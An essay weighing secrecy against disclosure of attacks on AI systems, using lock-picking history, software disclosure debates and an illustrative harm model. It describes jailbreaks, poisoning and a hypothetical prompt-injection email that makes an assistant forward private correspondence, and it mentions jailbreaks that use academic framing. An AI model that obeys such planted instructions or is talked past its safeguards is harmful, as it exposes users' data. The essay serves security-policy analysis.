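# Secrecy or disclosure of attacks on AI systems: which does more harm, and whether defenders need working attack code

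## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and the ways to disclose one

An attack on an AI system is a method of making it do something its developer or users do not want, such as misreading a road sign, writing what it should refuse to write, or revealing someone's private data. Every attack exploits a weakness in the system, called a flaw. People who find flaws (academics, security firms, hobbyists, the developers' own staff, sometimes criminals) have to decide whom to tell and how much. Security researchers call that decision disclosure, and they were arguing about it long before anyone attacked an AI system. Some hold that publishing a flaw helps attackers, while others hold that hiding it keeps defenders from learning about it. Some in the second group add that defenders need working attack code before they can build or test a defence.

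### Flaws and attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security and AI specialists, borrows its definition of a flaw from ordinary software, where a flaw is any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a written or unwritten security policy. This definition fits AI less well. Putting on sunglasses can also make a face-recognition system fail, and participants found it hard to say where ordinary behaviour ends and an attack begins. AI flaws also tend to come from the interaction between training data and training algorithm, so there may be no faulty line of code to point to. Someone who finds an AI flaw will often have an input that works but only a rough idea of why it works, which limits what they can disclose.

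The main kinds of attack differ in what the attacker wants. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed-limit signs, and altered images that made self-driving cars swerve into the opposite lane. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore the safeguards, such as refusal training or filters, that a developer adds to prevent harmful output. The attacker is usually the user, who wants something the developer has decided not to supply.

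With prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection and list "prompt injection" as a separate entry, but other writers may use the shorter term for either.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model performs badly in general or misbehaves only on occasions the attacker has chosen. Extraction attacks take a copy of the model, private data from its training, or the hidden instructions its developer gave it. In 2023 Musser and colleagues wrote that most attacks on AI had happened in research settings, but two years later Vassilev and colleagues described attacks under real-world conditions that were steadily growing in sophistication and impact.

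### What to tell, to whom, and when

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Part of their answer is that disclosure varies in what people share, with whom, and when.

A finder can disclose more or less of an attack. She can announce only that a flaw exists, or she can add the idea behind the attack, then the method in enough detail for a specialist to repeat it, then working attack code, and finally ready-made inputs that anybody can paste in. Unskilled attackers struggle to use a publication that comes without code or tools, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that unskilled defenders do too. They add that publishing the idea alone often prompts other people to do the work that makes it easy to apply. In AI, these levels of disclosure can be nearly the same, because when an attack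 is a paragraph of plain English, a precise description of the method reveals nearly all of it.

The audience can be nobody, the developer, a trusted group or everyone, and different parts of the same work can have different audiences. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, published their code but for some months sent the larger model only to researchers who asked. The timing can also vary. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model and released them in stages. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from software security, although it was holding back a whole model rather than a flaw in one.

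These choices can be combined freely. A finder may announce publicly today that a product is unsafe, give the developer the code tonight, and publish the method in the summer. She can always reveal more later, but she can't take back what she has already disclosed.

Two of the combinations have names. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) defines full disclosure as sharing all information about an attack with the public at once, and coordinated disclosure as a private report followed by publication after a delay that leaves time for fixes. To see how they differ from each other and from silence, suppose a company sells an assistant that reads its customers' email and can send messages for them. On 1 March a researcher finds that a stranger can write an email that makes the assistant forward private correspondence. She has one such email, and it works on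 the live product.

If she keeps silent, the company has no particular reason to look for the flaw. Her silence does no harm if nobody else ever finds it. But if a thief finds it in May, the customers will learn of it from the damage, if at all.

If she chooses coordinated disclosure, she sends the company her email and an explanation on 2 March, and they agree that she will publish on 1 June. Until then, the customers face the same risk as before and don't know about it. But engineers are working on the problem, and if the thief tries the attack in May, the flaw may already be fixed. On 1 June she still has to decide whether to publish the email itself or only describe it.

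Full disclosure means she posts everything on 1 March. Customers can switch the assistant off that afternoon, and makers of rival assistants can test their own products. But anyone who wants to steal correspondence can also copy her email, and attackers have it before the company starts work on a fix.

### Locksmiths, Blaze and the mailing lists

The debate over which of these is right began with locks. At the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, an American lock salesman, Alfred Charles Hobbs, opened two British locks that the public believed nobody could pick. *National Insecurity* (Kastner, 2006) reports that the Chubb "Detector" lock took him 25 minutes in front of witnesses, and the Bramah lock took him 51 hours over 16 days. The Bramah lock had sat in a Piccadilly shop window for half a century beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Alarmed bankers wrote to the newspapers,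 and some people began to ask whether anyone should discuss such things in public.

In 1853 Hobbs and Dodd argued in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* that the weaknesses of locks should be discussed openly. The book's best-known line is "Rogues are very keen in their profession", and it argues that rogues already know more than honest people could teach them. The owners of bad locks lack this knowledge and need it to protect themselves. Open discussion also makes people curious, which leads to better locks. The *Rudimentary Treatise* allows that some harm might follow but expects the good to far outweigh it.

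Computer-security researchers still quote this passage with approval, but Hobbs represented a rival lockmaker. Churchill (2015), in *Spectacles of Security*, argues that lock-picking contests were mainly marketing and improved the products less than many had hoped. Kastner, however, credits Hobbs with inspiring better locks at both Chubb and Bramah.

It is also unclear whether the rogues already knew. Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, reprinted a contemporary comment that the Encyclopaedia Britannica had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier. The comment added that very few people had known this, "fortunately for our safes", and that Hobbs had now taught the method to every lock-picker in England who had the tools and the dexterity. But Kastner reports that a Bramah employee had worked out how to pick his employer's locks by 1817 and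 advertised the service to owners who had lost their keys. These accounts can both be true, because a method may be in print for decades but known to only a few people until somebody uses it on a famous lock.

The argument broke out again a hundred and fifty years later, and by then the lock trade had come to favor secrecy. The computer scientist Matt Blaze points out in *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* that a standard 1953 manual on opening safes advised readers to destroy the book once they had mastered it. In *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002), Blaze, then at AT&T Labs, applied the methods of code-breaking to mechanical locks. He showed that a person with one ordinary key to a master-keyed building, and access to the lock it fits, could make the key that opens every door.

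Blaze first circulated the details quietly among locksmiths, police and security researchers. He then issued a public notice, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), because there were signs that the details had reached the underground. He reasoned that secrecy was no longer possible and that a general warning would do more good than harm. He knew of no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys.

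After the *New York Times* published Schwartz (2003), *Master Key Copying Revealed*, angry locksmiths wrote to Blaze. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003) reports that most of the letters complained both that everybody already knew about the attack and that it was far too dangerous to publish. Blaze thought these complaints contradicted each other, though they are easier to reconcile if "everybody" meant locksmiths. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith responding to the news story on a mailing list, wrote that everyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keys knew these techniques, which were over a hundred years old. Blaze considered it a scandal that the trade, from what he had heard, had known for more than half a century without warning its customers. Lock designs that resist the attack had failed in the market because buyers saw no reason to pay for them.

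The locksmiths did have a case for secrecy. Sassaman (2003) wrote on another list that the prevailing opinion in physical security was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. Looking back some two decades later, Blaze summarized the locksmiths' argument as a claim that a fix would be so expensive that everyone is better off if nobody talks. He granted that this had "kind of worked" for about a hundred years, but said he would publish again. Nobody seems to have counted the break-ins, and a master key made in this way leaves no trace.

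By then, programmers had moved much further towards openness. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, according to Hall and colleagues, researchers and concerned users shared software flaws through email chains and online magazines such as Bugtraq. The case for full disclosure relied heavily on the argument that a vendor has little reason to spend money on a flaw it can keep quiet. In January 2003, a contributor to the Full Disclosure mailing list applied this argument to lock companies. Howe (2003) replied on the list that publicity had not given the companies much incentive either, because the locks that withstood Blaze's attack were vulnerable to other attacks. Hall and colleagues report that security researchers now generally prefer a graded process to immediate publication, but still regard eventual publication as good practice.

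The AI debate takes much of its language from this tradition. Shevlane and Dafoe urge caution with that language, because letting users "make decisions for themselves" helps them little if no good solution exists, however empowering it sounds.

### Demonstrations and reference implementations

The lock contests also showed that a single demonstration can settle little. In 1890, Chubb's firm was still disputing accounts of its defeat. Churchill relates that the losers of other contests objected that someone had tampered with the lock, that it was a cheap model, or that no burglar would ever have such conditions. Spectators had no way to repeat the test and could only report what they had seen.

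A working attack, or proof of concept, is code or a set of inputs that demonstrates an attack on a real system. It may be a rough script that succeeded once on its author's machine. A reference implementation is a working attack that its makers document, maintain and share so that other people can reproduce it and test defences against it. For an AI system, the documentation would have to state which version of the model was attacked, with what settings, how many attempts the attack needed, and what counted as success. Maintenance matters because some organisations retrain their models continually on new data. Musser and colleagues observe that flaws in such systems can be short-lived, so an attack may stop working for reasons unrelated to any defence.

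CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends in *Securing AI* that people who disclose AI flaws try harder to supply working attacks. Defenders of ordinary software can often check for a flaw without exploiting it. CSET argues that this seems less true of AI systems, because organisations adapt them to their own users, and a flaw in one version may be absent from the next. CSET also judged that the attacks of the time were brittle, often failed, and were more useful as warnings than as threats. Brittle code is less useful to a criminal who copies it, but a defender also learns less from testing with it, since a failed attack may only mean that the code was poor.

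### Hiding a design and hiding a flaw

Critics of secrecy often call it "security by obscurity", a phrase that blurs secrecy about a system's design with secrecy about a known flaw. Hall and colleagues use it for the belief that hiding how a system works protects it adequately. Cryptographers have rejected that belief since Kerckhoffs's principle of 1883, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Either kind of secrecy can exist without the other. Blaze notes that the mechanics of master-keyed locks were no secret, but the lock trade kept their weakness to itself. Similarly, anyone can download and study an open-weight model, but a researcher may know a jailbreak for it that she has told no one about. A company may also conceal how its filter works without knowing of any flaw in it.

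The two secrets also differ in who controls them. A developer decides who sees its design, unless someone leaks or steals it, but nobody has that control over a flaw. Hall and colleagues stress that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack somebody found, so a finder who keeps quiet leaves the flaw there for the next person to find. They concede that if a developer has already built in the best protections available, concealing the design details may make an attacker's search harder. But that concession applies only to flaws nobody has found yet, so it doesn't justify a company's silence about a hole it knows of in its filter.

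## Weighing the harm of silence against the harm of publication

A finder choosing between silence and publication needs a rough idea of how many attackers each choice would arm and how much it would help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe broke that judgement down into factors. They borrowed the term "offense-defense balance" from international relations, where scholars use it to compare how easy it is to attack and to defend, and applied it to a piece of knowledge. They left out the benefits of open science beyond security, so research that does badly on their factors may still be worth publishing.

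### What attackers and defenders gain from a publication

An attacker gains nothing from reading about a method he would have had anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. He might discover the method himself or get it from another attacker, so one discovery matters more among criminals who trade with each other. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that secrecy was least likely to stop states and other very capable attackers, and that many others have less talent and computing power. They therefore reject the argument, sometimes made for publication, that such capable attackers make secrecy pointless. How much an attacker gains also depends on what the publication contains, because many people who could rebuild the code from a paper could never have had the idea behind it.

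AI is making it more likely that an attacker already knows about a flaw its finder is keeping secret. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) write in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI agents can find the same software flaw independently and cheaply.

An attacker must also be able to understand and use what he reads. He may not follow research, may not understand it, or may need money and skills that the publication doesn't supply. Even a purely defensive publication can help him, since describing a detector also shows how to avoid it. The makers of Grover, the fake-news model, found that articles their detector let through were harder to catch afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make such a detector freely available.

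Defenders may have the knowledge already too, in which case a warning adds little. It is worth most when a system has many hidden flaws and nobody knows which one attackers will use. Beyond that, the benefit to defenders depends on three things:

- **How many people will look for a solution.** Publication helps only if it brings in people or organisations who were not already working on the problem.
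- **Whether a solution exists.** A superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop or deter it, but some attacks overwhelm any defence.
- **What the solution costs to spread.** The owner of a website can change its code once for everybody. The owner of a building with bad locks has to change the hardware.

Nearly all of these factors favor publishing software flaws. A vendor can often write a fix in weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think it reasonable to publish software flaws once the vendor has had time to prepare a fix. They contrast this with research on enriching uranium, because the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against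 nuclear attack. The amount of damage a flaw could do changes only the size of publication's effect, not whether that effect is good or bad.

### The Goldilocks zone

The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have discovered what it describes on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

The range of attackers a publication helps depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. Ready-made attack code helps even people with hardly any skill, whom programmers call "script kiddies". An insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had helps even very able attackers, who would otherwise have missed it. One publication can therefore help different people in different ways. The idea matters most to strong attackers who had nearly reached it themselves. The code matters most to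 weaker attackers, since strong ones could reconstruct it from the paper, and the trained model matters most to people who couldn't afford to train their own.

The researcher with the email that makes an assistant forward private correspondence could announce only that the assistant obeys instructions in incoming mail. A skilled attacker could then probably work out the rest, but a novice probably couldn't. If she published the email itself, anyone who can copy and paste could use it. Under the release rules in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which concerns tests of how well models resist jailbreaks, whoever decides on disclosure should similarly consider whether the information only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

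### From misusing AI to attacking it

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does with software flaws. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits society rather than a machine, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Software might in theory detect fake voices, but using it could mean monitoring calls and flagging honest ones. A defender like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers, may also be the party most likely to have reached a published insight without help.

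But in these examples AI is the attacker's tool, and the argument needs adjusting when AI is the target. If a stranger's email can control an assistant, the weakness is in the assistant, and the company can change the assistant for all its customers at once. Spreading a fix therefore seems easier for a model that runs on its developer's own servers than for most software. For an open-weight model, it seems about as hard as changing every lock in a building, because the developer can't change copies that other people have downloaded.

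Jailbreaks fall in between. The flaw is in the model, but the victim may be a pensioner who receives a scam message and has never heard of the model that wrote it. The case resembles a software vulnerability as long as the developer can fix the flaw. Otherwise, the pensioner has to defend against the scam, and Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism applies in full. How far their conclusion applies to AI therefore depends largely on how well developers can fix AI flaws, and many fixes are partial.

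*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* deals with flaws in models directly, but its factors are close to theirs: severity, transferability, scalability, patchability and downstream consequences. Nobody has settled how these balance out in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats the offence-defence balance as an open problem and notes that tools for detecting software flaws may also help attackers find them.

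### Soldiers, programmers and terrorists

In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire started from a contradiction between computer-security experts, who believe that there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers, who believe that loose lips sink ships. He sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of his article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

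| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing is the right choice in the open-source case and secrecy in the military case. A working attack on a live AI system usually belongs under information sharing, since both sides can use it. The table is least useful here, because "a lot" on one side may be much more than "a lot" on the other. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a favourable review, calls the model "semi-mathematical" because Swire used only high and low rankings, not numbers. Farber (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, passed on another complaint, from reader David Byrden, that people who favour disclosure don't propose to disclose every last detail. A general warning about a flaw and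 the code that exploits it can belong in different boxes of the table.

Swire explains the contradiction by arguing that armies and programmers face different kinds of attack. A hidden defence works best the first time somebody attacks it. If attackers can easily try again and again, they learn from each attempt and the secrecy becomes less useful. He gives firewalls, mass-market software and encryption as examples, and a chatbot that anyone can question repeatedly seems to be another. He concludes that disclosure does most good where many outsiders use the system, where nobody can inform defenders without also informing attackers, and where no one has the authority to put a defence in place everywhere. An open-weight model fits that description well, but a model on one company's servers doesn't, because the company can order the fix itself.

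Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, examined when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They separate general information, which anyone can analyse to find unknown weaknesses, from target-specific information, which reveals a weakness the government already knows. A paper on why models obey hidden instructions would be general information, and the researcher's email would be target-specific.

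Releasing general information speeds up both sides' search for weaknesses. Terrorists who keep searching may find a better target, but the government is closing holes in the meantime. Release therefore helps if the government's side is sufficiently better at using the information. Shapiro and Siegel think it usually is, because a whole society of analysts is competing with small underground groups. AI developers can't count on the same advantage, since many people look for jailbreaks and some of them are very good at it.

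Shapiro and Siegel first consider target-specific information when there is only one target. Releasing the information makes terrorists more likely to learn of the weakness, but it can also make an attack less likely to succeed. They conclude that the government should always release it when terrorists probably know already and release would greatly improve protection, and never when terrorists probably don't know and the improvement would be small. With several targets, better defence at one may send attackers to another, just as fixing one company's assistant may send thieves to its rival's.

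Officials may also prefer secrecy for reasons unrelated to safety. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland-security officials, and 53 percent thought a political backlash would be "very likely" if they released information about a weakness that terrorists then exploited. A company that approves publication of an attack on its own product risks similar blame.

### An illustrative model

A small calculation shows how these factors interact. All its numbers are invented, and it describes no real system. Over a period of T days, ks attackers know the flaw if the finder keeps silent, and kp know it after she publishes. Each of them attacks once a day. The developer, once told, fixes the flaw on day t. An attack succeeds with probability s0 before the fix and s1 after it. The expected number of successful attacks is then:

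- **Silence:** ks · s0 · T
- **Immediate publication:** kp · [s0 · t + s1 · (T − t)]
- **Publication on the day of the fix:** ks · s0 · t + kp · s1 · (T − t)

The security writer Bruce Schneier described the same quantity in his newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001) as the area under a graph of danger over time. He wrote that supporters of secrecy and of full disclosure both want to shrink this area but disagree about how.

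Suppose the period is a year, the fix takes 30 days, and it cuts the success rate from 0.6 to 0.03. If the finder stays silent, each attacker succeeds 0.6 × 365 = 219 times. If the finder publishes at once, each attacker succeeds 18 times before the fix and about 10 times after it, or about 28 in all. Immediate publication therefore does less harm than silence if it multiplies the number of attackers by less than 219/28.05, or about 7.8.

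If she waits for the fix before publishing, the limit rises to 20. The first 30 days are then the same as under silence, so only the days after the fix matter. On those days, publication does less harm as long as kp · s1 is smaller than ks · s0, so the limit is s0/s1, however long the fix takes.

If the fix is poor and attacks still succeed with probability 0.4, the limits fall to about 1.4 for immediate publication and 1.5 for delayed publication. Publication could then do more harm than silence by adding just one attacker for every two who already knew. If the fix does nothing, both limits are 1, and any extra attacker makes publication more harmful than silence.

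In a fourth choice, the finder tells the developer, the developer fixes the flaw, and nobody ever publishes. The number of attackers stays at ks throughout, so the harm is ks · [s0 · t + s1 · (T − t)]. With 10 attackers under silence and 50 after publication, the totals for the year are as follows.

| | Good fix (s1 = 0.03) | Poor fix (s1 = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 2,190 | 2,190 |
| Immediate publication | 1,403 | 7,600 |
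| Publication on the day of the fix | 683 | 6,880 |
| Private report, fix, no publication | 281 | 1,520 |

The private report does the least harm in both columns, and other numbers wouldn't change that, because it does less harm than silence whenever the fix helps at all and less than publication whenever publication adds attackers.

Much depends on ks, which nobody can observe. If no attacker knows the flaw and none will find it, silence does no harm and publication can only add harm. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) makes this argument, and Rescorla defended it on a mailing list, saying that if a well-meaning finder tells no one, there is no reason to expect break-ins. Thor Lancelot Simon replied that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same flaws. Rescorla agreed that how often this happens was an open question.

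More elaborate models support the same conclusion. Landolt and colleagues review one by Canann, in which disclosure helps only if attackers can find flaws so easily that they will attack anyway, and if enough users still install the fix. In the terms used here, kp must be close to ks and s1 must be low. Landolt and colleagues' own model concerns the release of AI models that can find software flaws. In that model, defenders do best if they get a new AI model before attackers do. If both get it at once, attackers keep their advantage, because defenders have to test a fix and wait for users to install it. This result depends on ability estimates from a panel of language models, so it is a reasoned projection rather than a measurement. Landolt and colleagues also cite a real case of defenders getting a head start. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the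 Firefox browser before the model's public release.

Reporting a flaw privately may be a little less safe than it looks, because the fix can itself reveal the flaw. When a vendor releases new software, attackers can compare it with the old version to see what changed. Landolt and colleagues write that this used to take days or weeks and now takes hours. Attackers have less to compare when a model runs on a company's servers, though they will notice when an old attack stops working.

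### Why publish at all?

If a private report is always better under the formulas, the case for publishing must depend on something they leave out. The most familiar such factor is that some developers won't act without pressure. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, adds that companies keep secrets partly to gain an advantage over competitors, a motive unrelated to their customers' safety.

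Shapiro and Siegel give several examples of this. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu found weaknesses in the American milk supply that were fairly easy to fix, and they told government and industry months before publishing. The health department still tried to stop the article. Shapiro and Siegel point out that its objection made sense only if it knew the industry hadn't fixed the problem. American power companies began to take spare transformers seriously only after many articles about the shortage. When the US nuclear regulator revised its list of threats that power plants must withstand, it left out some weapons because the industry thought them too expensive to defend against.

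The model can include the chance that a private report without a deadline goes unanswered. Suppose that a publication deadline always produces a good fix in 30 days, and that there are 10 attackers before publication and 50 after it. Keeping the report private for good is then better only if the developer would fix the flaw without a deadline in about 79 percent of cases or more. That rate seems achievable for a developer with a good record, but not for one that ignores reports. If only a poor fix is possible, publication does more harm than an ignored private report.

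However, publicity doesn't always produce a fix. Schneier wrote in an earlier issue of Crypto-Gram (2000) that publishing flaws to speed up vendors works much better in theory than in practice. Rescorla's paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, reports no good data showing that embarrassment leads vendors to write more secure software, and it cites some anecdotes of vendors who didn't respond to embarrassment.

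A private report also helps only the defenders it reaches. Suppose a rival's assistant has the same flaw and the same 10 thieves attack it. The rival learns of the flaw only if the finder publishes, and then needs 30 days to make a good fix of its own. If she never publishes, the thieves make about 2,470 successful attacks on the two products in the year. If she publishes on the day of the first fix, they make 2,220, so in this case publishing does slightly less harm than silence. But if she can report the flaw privately to both companies, the total falls to about 560.

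The need to inform defenders is an argument for publishing only when the finder can't reach them privately. Shapiro and Siegel think private sharing is feasible when the weakness belongs to a known target, because the government knows whom to tell. Private sharing works badly when officials don't know which experts they need or what those experts would want to see. Someone who has broken one company's filter can write to that company, but if the flaw affects an open-weight model running inside thousands of products, she probably has no list of the people who run those products.

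Publication may also lead to a better fix. Wein and Manas Baveja studied the American border fingerprint system using test results that a government agency had put on its website. They found that people with poor-quality prints could pass undetected, and that taking prints from more of their fingers would largely solve the problem. The government was adopting a version of this fix when Shapiro and Siegel wrote. The system's managers had never considered the weakness, so they would not have known to ask Wein and Baveja for help.

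In the illustrative model, suppose the developer's own fix is poor and public research eventually produces a good one. With the same 10 and 50 attackers, publishing on the day of the poor fix does less harm than staying private only if the better fix is in place within about 45 days. Researchers would have more time if the model covered more than a year. A finding that improves many later systems could also bring much more benefit than the model counts.

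### Publication cannot be undone

A finder often won't know in advance whether the fix will be good, and she can't take back what she has published. In the table, publishing on the day of the fix leads to 683 successful attacks if the fix is good and 6,880 if it is poor. It is worth waiting a few weeks to find out whether the fix is good, at least if the private report has reached everyone who needs it.

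If it hasn't, waiting also does harm that she can't undo. While she tests the first company's fix, the thieves go on stealing letters from the rival's customers, in about six successful attacks a day. She may also lose the choice altogether if the attack leaks, as the details of Blaze's master-key attack seem to have done. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to begin with the choice that leaves the others open, but not to stay with it indefinitely.

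### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Finders often argue that their restraint would change nothing, because another researcher will publish the same thing soon. After OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt one and released it. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that holding back was futile. They showed that two capable students could do it, but their release also helped people in the Goldilocks zone, who couldn't have rebuilt the model themselves.

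Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision. They think a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten researchers with the same finding could each publish because they expect the other nine to, and each prediction would be correct. Shevlane and Dafoe still consider the possibility that an attacker will discover the method, because that doesn't depend on what researchers decide to publish.

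This rule is hard on someone who can't influence the others. If a rival group has announced that it will publish on Friday, a finder who ignores that date is planning badly. But the rival's plan gives her little reason to publish today. In the illustrative model with a good fix, if the rival publishes on day 10, before the fix is ready, staying quiet until then results in 240 fewer successful attacks than publishing at once. Her own paper would add as little for defenders as for attackers, because both will get the rival's. The coming publication does justify telling the developer immediately.

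A related argument is that a publication adds little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument too, for the same reason. That seems too strict, since a researcher can't withdraw papers that other people published years ago. Their advice to judge a line of research as a whole is more convincing, because a series of papers that each add little can turn a vague idea into a usable tool.

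For *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, the researcher jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by giving requests an academic or simulated setting. The paper names these strategies, which were already public, but omits the exact wording in case it helped attackers. This is sensible, because knowing a strategy is less useful than having a prompt that works. The researcher also didn't tell the three companies before publishing, reasoning that the general weakness was widely known. But the companies may not have known the wording that worked on their models, and the researcher could have sent it to them privately without helping attackers.

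## Hiding how a model or its defences work

Before anyone finds a flaw, the developer has already decided how much to tell the public about how its model works and what protects it. If hiding those details reliably stopped attacks, developers would have a good security reason to publish very little.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The standard argument against relying on a hidden design comes from military telegraphy. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates the second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, as saying that the cipher "must not require secrecy" and that an enemy can steal it "without causing trouble". The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

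Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the tables, code books and machines, not of the key. An army has to give these to many people, and the enemy may capture a copy in any battle. He condemned the French army's code dictionary for this reason. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries were free to copy. He also expected officers who had studied code-breaking to stop making the mistakes that revealed keys.

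Kerckhoffs' principle allows designers to keep a design secret, and doing so can still help. The wiki article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the German Enigma machine as an example. British code-breakers lost time because they didn't know how the keyboard connected to the rotors, although that wiring was not part of the key. They eventually read Enigma messages, and the article advises against relying on such secrets.

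### What could serve as a key in an AI system

Petitcolas concludes from the second and third requirements that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turn this rule into two tests for machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to work it out. A defence that draws fresh random numbers for every input can pass both tests, but one that adds the same random numbers to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find them by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

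The secrets AI companies keep are hard to protect and hard to replace once they leak. Training a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, is slow and expensive, so a company can't change them as easily as a password. Attackers who can't steal the weights can sometimes recover part of the model from its answers. A developer can rewrite a system prompt, the hidden instructions given to a model, in a minute, but the new version has to do the same job, so anyone who extracted the old one knows most of the new one. Attackers can learn about a filter each time it blocks one request and lets a similar one through, and changing it thoroughly may mean training it again.

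Companies can rely on some secrets, such as the passwords to their servers. These passwords protect a model's weights from theft, but they don't protect an AI assistant from malicious instructions in an email it reads. Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when outsiders can only send queries to the model.

Some researchers have tried to give models a secret key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed an image classifier with a public design and one secret component. They assumed the attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and can see the output for any input. The defence in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a secret key to alter each image just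 before the model receives it. According to the paper, attackers can't extract the key from the model or its training data, but the developer has to retrain the model to change the key.

Kerckhoffs thought it essential that a key could be changed, but he warned that this was often possible mainly in theory. He called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on during a long military campaign. A developer that needs a new training run for each new key will probably also put off changing it.

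*Sitatapatra* (2019) has the more modest aim of stopping an attack on one copy of an image model from working on every other copy. It builds a different mathematical function into each copy as its key. An attacker with access to one copy can still find images that fool it by watching its inputs and outputs, but those images no longer work on copies with other keys.

### How security researchers gave up on obscurity

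Hall and colleagues ask what AI developers can learn from computer security's move towards openness. Before modern cryptography, even critical military communications often depended on hidden methods. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated Kerckhoffs's principle as "the enemy knows the system". In 1991 the encryption company RSA offered prizes for solving the mathematical problems behind its products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology now runs competitions for new encryption methods and requires every entrant to publish a full description, so that anyone can look for weaknesses. Hall and colleagues call such public testing an essential best practice, even for encryption used in products whose wider design stays secret.

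The change took decades, and companies often responded with legal threats and attacks on researchers' reputations. Some systems still rely on obscurity, such as the software that stops people from copying films and music.

One of their examples is the attempt to make personal data anonymous. Organisations removed names from census records, Netflix viewing histories and other sensitive data, then published the rest, believing that nobody could identify the people in it. Around 2000, researchers began to show that people could be identified. Other experts had already voiced doubts, but the working attacks made organisations take the risk seriously. Researchers later developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for calculating some of these risks. None of this helped the people whose data was already online, because nobody could take it back.

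Hall and colleagues think several lessons carry over to AI. Developers should say which attacks a system does not withstand, precisely enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can check whether the developer claims to defend against it. They should invite outsiders to look for flaws and treat them well when they report any. Most people can't judge an AI system for themselves, and they often can't opt out of one that a police force or welfare office uses, so they need something like the testing and certification that let them trust bridges and medicines. Hall and colleagues think such checks depend on openness.

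The evidence for these lessons is mostly accumulated experience. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that much of it exists only as folklore and institutional memory, and they don't measure how many attacks openness prevented. They also note differences between AI and security that weaken the comparison. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private. Developers also build models and filters to score well on some measure, and people who know the measure can game it. Publishing the measure may therefore make the system worse at its job, and Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this in security. They still favor openness about such measures, but this argument for secrecy is stronger than any the lockmakers had.

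### Attacks on models the attacker has never seen

Attackers often don't need the hidden details, because an attack built on one model may also work on another. This is called transfer. The attacker looks for an altered image that fools a surrogate, which is a model that does the same task as the target, and then tries that image on the target. This often succeeds, probably because models that learn the same task from similar data rely on many of the same patterns.

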